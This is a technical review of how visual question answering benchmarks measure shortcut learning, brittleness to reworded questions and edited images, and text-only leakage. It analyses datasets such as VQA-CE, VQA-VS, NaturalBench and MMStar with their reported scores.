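A lower score on exceptions doesn't prove that a model uses the mined rules. Dancette and colleagues therefore looked for rules whose answers always agreed with a model's, including on questions where the rule is wrong. They list 11 rules that always agree with both BUTD and ViLBERT. One rule answers "surfing" when the question contains "doing" and the picture contains a man, a surfboard and a hand. It matches 55 validation questions, and both models answered "surfing" to all of them. The question-only model gave that answer to only 24% of them, so the agreement depends on the picture.

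A model that really recognises surfing would also answer "surfing" to the 48 questions for which that is right, so only the seven exceptions can show whether the model recognises surfing or follows the rule. The reported confidences imply that the 11 rules together match 142 questions, about 25 of which are exceptions. Five of the rules each match only five or six questions, including one or two exceptions. These rules are also the best matches among more than a million, and some rules that match so few questions would agree with a model by chance.

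Shared mistakes are some evidence that a model relies on the same shortcut as the rule. An open question has many wrong answers, so a model making unrelated errors would be unlikely to give the rule's answer every time. But errors in object detection can also lead a rule and a model to the same wrong answer. In one exception to the skateboarding rule, the detector had labelled a scooter a skateboard. BUTD and ViLBERT also work from detected objects, so a similar error could have led them to the same answer without any shortcut.

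Dancette and colleagues repeated the analysis with human-supplied object labels. BUTD then scored 37.77 on the exceptions and 77.52 on the easy questions, so wrong labels in the rules explain only a small part of the gap. They also checked exceptions by hand and found that only a minority had wrong or ambiguous answers, but they give no count. Such cases could matter a lot among 25 exceptions. For example, a rule that predicts "tennis racket" is right for only one of its three questions, but the expected answer to the other two might be "racket".

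The shared errors are consistent with a model that has learned these co-occurrences. They don't show whether the model always relies on them or does so only when it can't make out the detail it needs to answer the question. A direct test would remove the racket from the image and check whether the answer changes.

### Nine kinds of shortcut

GQA-OOD and VQA-CE each use a single definition of an unusual question. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built VQA-VS to test nine kinds of shortcut separately. They pooled the public VQA v2 questions and split them at random into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing. Researchers must train a model once on the new split, but can then evaluate it on the ordinary test and nine tail tests.

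Each test question belongs to nine groups. One is based on its opening words, others on a keyword or an object in the picture, and the rest on pairs and combinations of these. To choose the keyword, Si and colleagues compare how often a word and the correct answer occur together with how often they would by chance:

log [ f(w, a) / (f(w) × f(a) / K) ]

Here f counts the questions that contain the word w, have the answer a, or both, and K is the total number of questions. Suppose that among 100,000 questions, "banana" appears in 200 and "yellow" is the answer to 1,000. By chance, they would occur together in two questions. If they occur together in 80, the value is log 40, and "banana" will probably be the keyword of a question whose answer is "yellow". Si and colleagues then apply the same entropy threshold and 1.2 rule as GQA-OOD to find the rare answers in each group.

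The table lists the tail tests by the number of groups in the training data.

| Questions grouped by | Groups | BUTD | BUTD with LMH | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 65 | 32.43 | 33.36 | 36.46 |
| Object | 81 | 33.39 | 33.72 | 37.69 |
| Two objects | 3,995 | 41.31 | 41.39 | 46.40 |
| Opening words and object | 4,992 | 46.45 | 46.15 | 53.54 |
| Keyword | 16,932 | 45.10 | 43.97 | 51.95 |
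| Opening words and keyword | 61,020 | 55.29 | 53.23 | 63.22 |
| Keyword and object | 101,042 | 54.29 | 51.14 | 62.46 |
| Two keywords | 119,900 | 56.06 | 54.76 | 64.17 |
| Opening words, keyword and object | 183,683 | 56.92 | 54.97 | 67.44 |
| None (ordinary test) | | 65.20 | 56.89 | 72.21 |

Si and colleagues conclude from models' lower scores on the tail tests that the models learn all nine shortcuts. This conclusion calls for caution because the scores in the table rise almost steadily with the number of groups. When a group's questions share only a dog in the picture, answers such as "yes", "no" and "2" are common and almost all others are rare. The tail test then contains unusual answers of every kind, and a model could do badly on it without linking dogs to any answer. The tests also overlap, since 79% of the rare-answer questions grouped by opening words are in the test grouped by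 object.

VQA-VS uses the correct answer to choose each question's keyword, which may also hide some shortcuts. For example, Dancette and colleagues found a rule that predicts "white" for the colour of snow but fails on a pink snow suit. In VQA-VS, the keyword for that question would be the word most strongly associated with "pink", perhaps "suit", so the question might not count as an exception for "snow".

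A separate experiment gives better evidence that training on common patterns hurts accuracy on rare answers. Si and colleagues trained BUTD on sets of equal size but with different shares of common-answer examples. As the share rose, accuracy on rare answers fell substantially for every kind of shortcut, while accuracy on common answers levelled off once these examples made up only 30% of the training data. A larger share of common-answer examples also leaves fewer rare-answer examples to train on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a learned shortcut from the effect of having fewer rare-answer examples.

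LMH improves BUTD's score by less than a point on three of the nine tail tests and lowers it on the other six. It also lowers the score on the ordinary test by more than eight points. The self-supervised method of Zhu and colleagues lowers the average tail score from 46.80 to 45.62. It beats plain BUTD, by about a quarter of a point, only when Si and colleagues use questions with rare answers to choose which saved version of the model to test. LXMERT averages 53.70 without any bias-reduction method, so pretraining on more varied data helped, unlike the bias-reduction methods.

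### Whether rare answers are harder to see

A rare answer may also name something small, partly hidden or uncommon in the photographs a model has trained on. In one GQA-OOD example, the question is which kind of clothing is white, and the correct answer is "glove". LXMERT and BUTD both answered "coat". A glove takes up less of a picture than a coat, so the mistake could come from a prior favoring "coat", poor visual recognition or both.

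GQA-OOD reduces this problem because it defines rarity within a group of questions. Red violets are rare, but red appears thousands of times in the training data. Another question asks whether a brown shirt is brown or blue, and BUTD chose blue even though both colours are common. The problem is worse for VQA-VS when it groups questions broadly, and for VQA-CE, where an answer can count as an exception just because it is rare overall.

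When Kervadec and colleagues gave a model the correct list of objects in place of the photograph, its accuracy hardly fell as answers became rarer. This is evidence that errors in recognizing objects contribute to the drop in accuracy on rare answers. Such a drop is therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning, even when it is good evidence that a model has trouble with unusual scenes.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

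Recent papers mostly report a single GQA-OOD score that combines common and rare answers. *OAD-Promoter* (2025) lists a score of about 49 for LLaVA-1.5 with a few worked examples. PaliGemma-3B scored 41.44 on GQA and 29.33 on GQA-OOD before Huang and colleagues trained it on a tenth of GQA's training data, and 67.00 and 53.97 afterward. The gap was about 12 points before training and 13 after, so PaliGemma probably didn't acquire it from GQA's training questions.

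*OODBench* (2026) tests larger models on its own test sets. GPT-4o (2024) scores 86.72 on familiar items, 74.94 on one shifted set and 58.92 on a harder one, where guessing would give about 50. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's score on the harder set from 56.95 to 68.93 but lowered its score on the other shifted set from 77.25 to 68.55. The lower scores on shifted items show that large models can also lose much of their accuracy on unusual material, though these items aren't comparable with the tail questions in GQA-OOD.

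The most useful recent figures are for VQA-CE, where PaliGemma scored 30.68 on the exceptions before training on VQA v2 and 71.73 afterwards. Its overall VQA v2 scores and the sizes of the two sets imply an accuracy on the remaining questions of about 64 before training and 92 after. The gap between exceptions and other questions narrowed from about 34 points to 21, compared with about 41 for ViLBERT in 2021.

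If shortcuts learned from VQA v2 were the main cause of the gap, training on VQA v2 should have widened it. The gap narrowed instead, which suggests that the exceptions are harder for other reasons too, or that PaliGemma had already learned similar patterns from its original data, since rackets and tennis also appear together on the web. Before training, PaliGemma may also have lost more points for badly formatted answers on open questions than on yes/no questions, which would exaggerate the earlier gap. The exceptions are also VQA v2 validation questions. If PaliGemma had already seen them, as its very high VQA v2 scores suggest, the score of 71.73 partly reflects memorization.

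## Asking the same thing twice with one detail changed

Rare answers can be harder to see in a photograph, and two separate datasets may differ in their photographs, objects and types of question all at once. Linked items avoid much of this problem because they differ in only a single detail. Suppose a model answers "two" when asked how many dogs are in a photograph, and "three" when the question is reworded. The photograph is the same both times, so small dogs or poor light can't explain the change in answer.

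If the question is how many dogs are in a picture, rewording it or removing a lamp from behind the dogs should not change the answer, but removing one of the dogs should. A model that doesn't use the picture gives the same answer whether the lamp or a dog is removed, so its perfect stability in the lamp test means little unless its answers are also right.

Many tests that change one detail report group accuracy, the share of linked question sets in which a model answers every question correctly. The paired pictures in VQA v2 were an early example of linked items. Linking items doesn't fully control for difficulty, since the change itself can make an item harder. A reworded question may contain a rarer word, and removing one dog from a picture may leave only a dog that is half hidden by a sofa.

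### Rewording the question

*Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced VQA-Rephrasings, which uses one question for each of the 40,504 photographs in the VQA v2 validation set. People wrote three new versions of each question. They saw the correct answer and had to keep it the same. Annotators then rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 new versions for changing the meaning or for bad grammar, and writers replaced them. This check deals with the main weakness of automatic rewording, which often changes the right answer. In one example, a model answered "yes" to "Is it safe to turn left?" and "no" to "Can one safely turn left?"

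Each question now has four versions, including the original. If a model answers c of them correctly, its consensus score for k versions is the share of all possible sets of k versions in which every answer is right:

C(c, k) / C(4, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model with three right answers out of four scores 3/4 for k = 1, 3/6 for k = 2, 1/4 for k = 3 and zero for k = 4. The score for k = 4 is group accuracy. An answer counts as right here if it earns any credit under the VQA formula, so the scoring is generous.

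In each pair below, the first score is for ordinary training and the second is for a training method that Shah and colleagues proposed.

| Model | All four versions right | Accuracy on the new versions |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 32.76 | 46.87 |
| BUTD | 34.47 → 42.55 | 51.22 → 52.58 |
| Pythia | 39.49 → 44.30 | 54.20 → 55.65 |
| BAN | 39.87 → 48.18 | 55.87 → 56.59 |

MUTAN answered 56.68% of all versions correctly. It got all four versions right for 32.76% of the questions, compared with the roughly 10% (0.5668⁴) expected if its errors had fallen at random, so its errors were concentrated on certain questions. But wording also mattered. When MUTAN answered one version correctly, it answered the other three correctly only 58% of the time.

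The rewording also hurt more than it helped, with MUTAN scoring 59.08 on the original questions and 46.87 on the new versions. The original questions probably resemble the training questions more closely, since both come from VQA v2. The drop is brittleness in the ordinary sense, because people had confirmed that the new versions meant the same thing.

The proposed training method has the model write a new question from the picture and its own answer, then rewards it for giving the same answer to that question. With this training, the share of questions answered correctly in all four versions rose by five to eight percentage points, but accuracy on the new versions rose by only about one. Consistency improved mostly because the models' errors were concentrated in fewer questions.

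### Removing an object from the photograph

In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) edited the photographs instead. For their IV-VQA dataset, they removed an object irrelevant to the question, so the answer should stay the same. For CV-VQA, they removed one of the objects the question asks the model to count, so the answer should fall by one. (They are a different team from Agrawal and colleagues, who made VQA-CP.)

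For IV-VQA, a program matches words in the question and answer to the 80 object types labelled in COCO, so that "biker" counts as a person. It then picks a type that neither the question nor the answer mentions, and an image-generating network paints over every example of it. The program skips objects that fill 10% or more of the picture or overlap much with the object the question is about. It uses only questions to which all ten annotators gave the same answer. CV-VQA has stricter limits, including no overlap between the removed object and others of its type.

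Agarwal and colleagues tested a simple network (CNN+LSTM), a model that gives more weight to relevant parts of the picture (SAAA) and a model that assembles reusable modules (SNMN). The figures are percentages of the edited items.

| | CNN+LSTM | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV-VQA: answer changed | 17.89 | 7.85 | 6.52 |
| Right before, wrong after | 7.44 | 3.47 | 2.85 |
| Wrong before, right after | 6.93 | 2.79 | 2.55 |
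| CV-VQA: answer did not fall by one | 81.41 | 78.44 | 78.92 |
| Right before, wrong after | 28.69 | 31.66 | 32.35 |
| Wrong before, right after | 20.57 | 25.38 | 23.51 |

On IV-VQA, almost 8% of SAAA's answers change after the photographs are edited, but its accuracy falls by only 0.7 points because the newly correct answers nearly offset the newly wrong ones. Comparing average scores on the original and edited photographs would miss most of this instability. SAAA is more accurate than SNMN on the original questions (70.26 against 66.04) but slightly less stable.

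Agarwal and colleagues argue that an irrelevant edit should almost never turn a wrong answer into a right one. If the edit merely pushed the simple network towards a random choice among its 3,000 possible answers, this would happen for about 0.013% of the items, but they observed it for 6.93%. The 0.013% baseline is too low, however, because yes/no questions have only two plausible answers, so even a small disturbance will often correct a wrong one.

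Smears or odd textures in the repainted patch, rather than the missing object, could also cause the disturbance. Three people checked each of about 4,960 edited items, and in 91% of cases all three agreed that the answer still held, but people may overlook a smear that affects a model. Repainting a patch of empty wall would be a useful control, because if the answers changed just as often, the repainting would be the cause.

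Editing artefacts are a less convincing explanation for the CV-VQA results. The same kind of editing changed only 7.85% of SAAA's answers on IV-VQA, although those questions weren't limited to counting. On CV-VQA, SAAA's answer failed to fall by one after an object was removed in 78.44% of cases. SAAA could have been right both before and after the removal in at most the other 21.56%, so at least 59% of its correct counts became wrong.

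If SAAA habitually answered "2", removing one dog from a picture of two would make its answer wrong, while removing one from a picture of three would make its answer right. The edits can't show how often SAAA relied on this habit, but they show that many of its correct answers were poor evidence that it could count.

### Joining questions with "and", "or" and "not"

*VQA-LOL* (2020) changes the logic of the question. A model that answers "yes" to both "Is there a dog?" and "Is it raining?" should also answer "yes" to "Is there a dog and is it raining?" and "no" to "Is there a dog and is it not raining?" The dataset contains combined questions like these, as well as questions with antonyms. Leading models had trouble with them, even when they could answer the separate questions.

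These are closer to reasoning failures than the ones above, because the model has already recognised both facts and only has to combine them. But a model may fail on joined questions because its training data contained few of them.

The paper's own model adds a penalty during training when its answers to the parts and to the whole don't fit together. The penalty takes its name from the Fréchet bounds in probability theory. If p and q are the probabilities of "yes" for the two parts, the probability that both are true must satisfy

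max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for one question and 0.8 for another, the probability of "yes" for the two joined by "and" has to lie between 0.7 and 0.8. The new model did substantially better on joined questions and kept its performance on ordinary ones, so the difficulty was at least partly a lack of suitable training. But a higher score alone wouldn't prove that a model had learned logic. If half of the simple questions have the answer "yes" and the paired questions are unrelated, three quarters of the "and" questions have the answer "no", and a model can learn to favor "no" unless someone balances the answers.

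Li and colleagues reported in 2021 that models pretrained on images and text had already greatly raised the best scores on earlier robustness tests. VQA-LOL and the other datasets above, like VQA-CP, reuse VQA v2 material that later models have trained on, so high scores on them may partly reflect familiarity with that material. Linked items built from other pictures are a clearer test of recent models.

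### Two pictures and two questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) arranges unedited photographs in groups of two, with two questions for each group. Each question has a different answer for each photograph, and each photograph has a different answer to each question, as in this invented example:

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dog on the sofa? | yes | no |
| Is the dog on the floor? | no | yes |

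As with the pairs in VQA v2, a model that ignores the picture answers each question correctly for one picture and incorrectly for the other. It scores 50% on individual items but never gets all four right, so its group accuracy is 0%. A model that ignores the question gets the same scores, because it gives the same answer to both questions about each picture.

Guessing separately on each item does slightly better. Each guess has a 1/2 chance of being right, so the chance of getting all four right is (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. Some models do worse. The smaller version of BLIP-2 scored 56.2% on individual items but only 2.1% on groups, because it often gave the same answer to a question for both pictures.

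The team used CLIP and BLIP-2, which can score how well a caption fits a picture, to search Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. They looked for pairs in which these models matched a picture with the other picture's caption. The search produced about 2,000 pairs of similar photographs, and annotators discarded around 800 in which one caption fitted both. The team then used ChatGPT to write questions, based on the two captions, that should have opposite answers. Two people had to agree on the right answer for each picture, and either could reject an item as unanswerable. When an item failed, the team tried up to three new sets of questions.

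Adding pictures from DOCCI, a collection with much longer captions, brought the English part of the dataset to 7,600 items in 1,900 groups. Most items are yes/no questions, and the rest are multiple-choice with two options.

Questions did not have to fool a VQA model to enter the test, which limits the selection effects found in AdVQA. Some may remain, because many of the tested models use CLIP to process pictures and may share the mistakes that led to these pairs being included.

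### How much group accuracy magnifies errors

The last column below gives the group accuracy each model would have if its errors were independent, which is its accuracy on individual items raised to the fourth power.

| | Individual items | Both pictures right for a question | All four right | All four if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
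| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4 with vision | 75.0 | 52.5 | 26.2 | 31.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| BLIP-2, smaller version | 56.2 | 14.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 |

The model o3 trails people by 37 points on group accuracy but by only 11 on individual items. Its group score is almost exactly what it would be if its errors were independent, so the larger gap adds little information about o3. Comparing a group score with an ordinary accuracy score, such as 55 on *NaturalBench* with 80 on VQA v2, would greatly overstate the difference.

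For the older models, group accuracy does reveal something more. LLaVA-1.5 falls almost eight points short of the independent figure, and the scores for both pictures explain why. If a model always picks one of the two answers on offer, getting exactly one picture right means that it gave the same answer twice. The share of questions on which this happened is

2 × (accuracy on individual items − both pictures right)

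which gives 58.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and 25.4% for o3. With independent errors, the shares would be about 43% and 24%. LLaVA-1.5 therefore tended to repeat itself, while o3 repeated itself about as often as scattered errors would make it.

*NaturalBench* also tests whether models that repeat an answer still respond to the picture. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the picture with the dog on the sofa and 0.7 for the other picture. It outputs "yes" both times, but it has ranked the pictures correctly. When the team set a separate cut-off for each question, which forced the model to give different answers for the two pictures, GPT-4o's score for getting both right rose from 65.0 to 94.0, and LLaVA-1.5's rose from 38.6 to 86.2. The models had picked up many of the differences between the pictures, but a general preference for "yes" or for option "B" hid this in their answers.

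Part of that gain comes from an easier task, because moving the cut-off uses the fact that the two answers differ. A random ranking would get both pictures right half of the time, compared with a quarter for ordinary guessing. GPT-4o's 94.0 is still far above chance on the easier task, so the adjusted score is evidence about what the model can see. It doesn't show that the model could answer a question about one picture correctly without using information about the other.

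### Familiar things with an unfamiliar count

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on pictures made to contradict common knowledge, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Many earlier tests of this type put the false expectation in the question, which makes it hard to tell whether the wording or the picture misled the model.

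An image generator drew familiar animal species from the side and then added a leg to each animal. People kept 91 clear pictures, 23 of three-legged birds and 68 of five-legged mammals. Image generators also made the logos. Ordinary code drew the flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions, and grids of dots or lines in which one cell broke the pattern. Each picture appears in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

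The first column of scores gives the average for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last column gives the average for three models trained to mark the position of each object they count.

| Subject | Five general models | GPT-5 | Three pointing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.12 | 4.76 | 56.35 |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.13 | 14.95 | 15.22 |
| Flags | 9.25 | 25.83 | 50.28 |
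| Chess pieces | 26.25 | 84.72 | 32.06 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26 | 18.15 | 38.69 |
| Optical illusions | 50.87 | 48.48 | 53.37 |
| Patterned grids | 22.44 | 18.15 | 6.15 |
| Average | 17.05 | 30.72 | 36.02 |

The averages slightly overstate the models' performance, because half of the illusions are unaltered and the questions about them are yes/no, so guessing would score about 50 on that part. Without the illusions, the five general models average 11.4 and GPT-5 averages 27.8. Grok-4, released in the same summer as GPT-5, scored 17.71 overall. These models are all from 2025, so their scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

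Vo and colleagues first tested the five general models on unaltered pictures, and all five scored 100%. This shows that the models knew the subjects, but not that they could count the parts, since a model can answer from memory that a puma has four legs. The fall from 100% to 17% may therefore not involve any loss of counting ability.

The wrong answers are more informative than the drop in accuracy. On the altered pictures, 75.70% of the answers matched the familiar version, and random miscounting would not favour the usual number so strongly. When Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right about altered pictures only 25.11% of the time, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

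This bias can come from a pattern within the image as well as from common knowledge. The patterned grids were new, so no model could have memorised them, yet 43.45% of the answers for the odd cell fit the surrounding pattern.

### Whether the models could see the change

The extra legs were visible to people, who could count them almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. Moondream-2B, a pointing model with only about two billion parameters, counted 74.36% of the animals' legs correctly, and Molmo-72B reached 90.11% when it marked the legs before counting. The pictures therefore contained enough information, but the general models may process them in less detail than the pointing models do. If a thin extra leg is hard for a model to see, the usual number is a sensible guess.

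To find out where the information is lost, Vo and colleagues examined a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has half a billion parameters. A simple classifier trained on the numbers its image encoder produces distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. With numbers from the last layer of the language model, accuracy was still 89.08%. The full model scored 49.71% and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

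This conclusion is less secure because the image generator had edited the five-legged animals once more than the four-legged ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of editing instead of counting legs. A second experiment avoids this problem by using images of four or five plain rectangles. The classifier scored 99.42% and the full model 65.52%, so the model also failed to use information from its encoder when no common knowledge was involved. The full model was more accurate on rectangles than on animals, which is consistent with knowledge of the usual leg count further reducing its accuracy on the animals.

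Artefacts can't explain the low scores in general, because the models also failed on flags and boards that code had drawn cleanly.

Adding a name to the picture is a cleaner test of common knowledge. Vo and colleagues printed a title such as "Adidas" above each picture and changed nothing else. The stripes were just as visible, but the average score of the five models fell from 17.05 to 12.56. Removing the background instead raised the score to 38.14 and cut the share of familiar answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. That result is harder to interpret because a logo or a pair of legs may also be easier to count on its own.

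Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, also used printed words as an edit that should not change the answer, placing misleading text over VQA v2 photographs. They tested models built on several image encoders. Accuracy fell, but less for models with the newer SigLIP 2 encoder. Some of the drop may not reflect brittle reasoning, because the text can cover the object in question, and it changes the right answer if the question is about writing in the picture.

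In experiments by Vo and colleagues, telling models to look more carefully helped little. Instructing them to rely only on what is visible raised the average score by 1.87 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.70. A version of o4-mini that could crop and enlarge pictures used its tools on about 30% of the questions and got 51.59% of those right, compared with 25.08% overall. The model chose when to use the tools, so those questions may have been easier for it. On the animal questions, it was right only 8.33% of the time even when it used the tools.

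## Asking the question without the picture

Editing one detail of a photograph tests whether a model responds to that detail. A blunter experiment removes the whole photograph and measures how many questions the model still answers correctly. That accuracy is the part of its score that the model can get without the image.

Researchers test models without the picture in two main ways, and the results mean different things. They can train a blind baseline on questions and answers alone, which measures how well training on similar questions lets a model predict answers from the wording. They can also take an already trained model that normally receives pictures and give it no image, a blank one, or an unrelated one. This measures how that particular model behaves without the right picture, and its score may be low only because it refuses to answer.

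Neither method finds the highest score a system could get without the picture. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) calculates that maximum for a test in which models read the scale of a ruler in a video. The ruler has one of three equally common scales, so a system that always reports the same scale can be right a third of the time. Few VQA datasets are simple enough for such a calculation, so a blind model's score is usually only a lower limit on the maximum.

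### Blind baselines on AdVQA and AVQA

Sheng and colleagues trained BERT, a text-only language model, to answer VQA questions without the pictures. It scored 39.47 on VQA v2 and 26.9 on AdVQA. Most models that were given both the picture and the question also scored between 25 and 29 on AdVQA, although they had beaten BERT by 18 to 34 points on VQA v2.

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on AVQA, training one version of UNITER-Base normally and another with all image features set to zero.

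| Training data | Input | VQA v2 | AVQA round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Picture and question | 72.70 | 17.91 | 18.55 | 20.17 |
| Standard | Question only | 45.81 | 17.82 | 17.03 | 21.32 |
| AVQA only | Picture and question | 59.99 | 25.66 | 24.91 | 24.75 |
| AVQA only | Question only | 38.21 | 20.37 | 21.49 | 22.89 |

With standard training, a model scores 27 points higher on VQA v2 when it sees the picture, but the picture makes almost no difference on AVQA. In AVQA's third round, the model even scores about a point higher without it. After training on AVQA's own questions, the model gains five points from the picture in the first round but only two in the third.

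Li and colleagues also checked whether a change in answer frequencies could explain the low scores by applying the random-picture penalty. On VQA-CP, where common answers become rare, the penalty raised BUTD's score from 40.62 to 43.96. On the AVQA validation set, however, BUTD fell from 23.91 to 23.79 and UNITER-Base from 25.04 to 24.70. AVQA's difficulty therefore probably doesn't come from a simple reversal of the training answer frequencies.

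### Why a tie with a blind model can mislead

It is tempting to conclude that the full models ignored the pictures in AdVQA. The scores for each type of answer don't support that.

| Model | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for each type | 62.28 | 31.11 | 9.29 |
| BERT, question only | 67.58 | 26.87 | 9.25 |
| MoViE+MCAN, retrained copy | 52.74 | 33.62 | 14.56 |
| ViLBERT | 55.58 | 29.49 | 16.67 |
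| VisualBERT | 55.51 | 32.29 | 17.66 |
| M4C | 56.67 | 38.04 | 22.73 |

BERT beats the full models by 11 to 15 points on yes/no questions but loses to them by 5 to 13 points on "other" questions. Their total scores are similar because these differences partly cancel out. VisualBERT scores nearly twice as high as BERT on "other" questions, most likely because it can see the picture. On number questions, however, ViLBERT does slightly worse than a rule that always answers "2".

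The yes/no result follows from how the test's questions were selected. Keeping only the questions that a model with access to the image got wrong removes those the image helped it answer, so a model given only the question can match or even beat one that also receives the image.

VQA v2 gives a fairer estimate of how much these models use pictures, because nobody selected its questions for making models fail. Equal scores with and without the pictures on AdVQA or AVQA still mean that the models got little useful information from those particular photographs.

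### Questions that language models can answer alone

Recent vision-language models contain a large language model trained on much of the web, so they have far more knowledge to draw on than BERT did. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, gave 22 language models only the text of six popular tests. Gemini Pro correctly answered 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, a set of college-level problems with pictures, where random choice scores 22.1%. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, at least six of eight strong language models answered correctly from the text alone.

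Some of these questions contain their own answers, such as one asking for the shape of a "round dirt circle". Others need only general knowledge, such as one asking for the capital of Nebraska. A third group seems to need the picture, yet models answer correctly without it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to test questions leaking into the training data.

To estimate leakage, they compare each vision-language model's score with pictures (S_v), its score without them (S_wv), and the score of the language model it was built from (S_t).

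gain from pictures = S_v − S_wv

leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

Sphinx-X-MoE scores 44.8 on MMMU with pictures and 43.6 without them, a gain of 1.2 points from pictures. Its underlying language model scores 25.7, and the leakage is the 17.9-point difference between that score and the 43.6 without pictures.

The leakage figure also includes other effects of training. A language model may refuse to answer a question about a missing picture, or answer in the wrong format, and training on visual questions can fix both problems without exposing the model to any test item. Sphinx's language model scores 25.7 on MMMU without worked examples and 35.1 with two. Using the higher score as the baseline, the leakage would be 8.5 points, less than half the original estimate.

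Refusals also distort the gain from pictures, because they count as wrong answers. A model that declines to answer without a picture will seem to rely on pictures more than a model that guesses.

Chen and colleagues then built MMStar, a test whose questions were meant to require the picture. They took 22,401 questions from the six tests and dropped any that more than two of eight language models answered correctly, which left 11,607. Three experts chose 1,500 of these by hand. The best vision-language model of the time, GPT-4V, scored 57.1% on MMStar, while text-only models stayed close to the 24.6% expected from random choice.

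The filtering itself partly produces that second result. If eight models guessed independently among four options, three or more would be right on about 32% of the questions, and the filter would drop those questions too. All eight filtering models score below chance on the finished test, partly because of refusals to answer. A few smaller models not used for filtering score at or slightly above chance, which is better evidence that MMStar's text reveals little about the answers.

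The problem extends beyond the six tests that Chen and colleagues examined. *DatBench* (DatologyAI team, 2026) reports that up to 70% of the questions in some evaluations can be solved without the image.

### Training a blind model on the test itself

A language model that has never seen a test can't exploit patterns specific to it, so an ordinary blind score may miss them. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers look for these patterns before releasing a test by using cross-validation, in which a model trains on part of the data and predicts the rest.

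1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts and discard the pictures.
2. Train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Let it answer the fifth part. For a multiple-choice question, record the probability it gives to the correct option.
4. Repeat until each part has been held out once, so that every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it.
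5. Average these scores and subtract what the same language model scored before training. The difference estimates how much it learned from patterns in the test.
6. Inspect the questions with the highest scores, then rewrite them, remove them or accept the bias. After removing a batch, run the procedure again, because the answers to the remaining questions may have become more predictable.

The table gives the blind scores of Qwen2-7B before and after this training. VSI-Bench questions cover distances, sizes and counts in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench questions cover the position, depth and number of objects. Many questions in both benchmarks come from templates.

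| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Brown and colleagues found some of the patterns by tallying answers. The answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench is "2", and the same skew inflated scores on the first VQA dataset. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

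An ordinary blind test would not have shown the difference between MMStar and VSI-Bench. Before training, Qwen2-7B scores about 25% on the multiple-choice questions in each. After training, its score on these questions rises by 13.6 points for VSI-Bench but only 5.4 for MMStar.

Models can learn such patterns without training on the test itself. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. Someone who saw only the first figure might have thought the model's spatial understanding had improved.

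Handwritten filters then removed 54% of the VSI-Bench questions. The trained model's score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged. Automatically removing the highest-scoring questions within each question type widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

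Removing questions reduces coverage, as other kinds of filtering do. The filters took out 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues also warn that a small gain from training doesn't prove a test is free of text-only shortcuts, because a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. No text-only check can find a shortcut that involves the picture, such as guessing "tennis" whenever a racket appears.

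### Withholding images from leading models

Medical test questions often describe the patient at length, which can make the image less necessary. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions in two sets named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.89% to 67.56% on the NEJM set, but only from 86.59% to 82.91% on the JAMA set. GPT-4o lost 30 points on NEJM and one on JAMA, so how much a model seems to need the images depends heavily on the questions.

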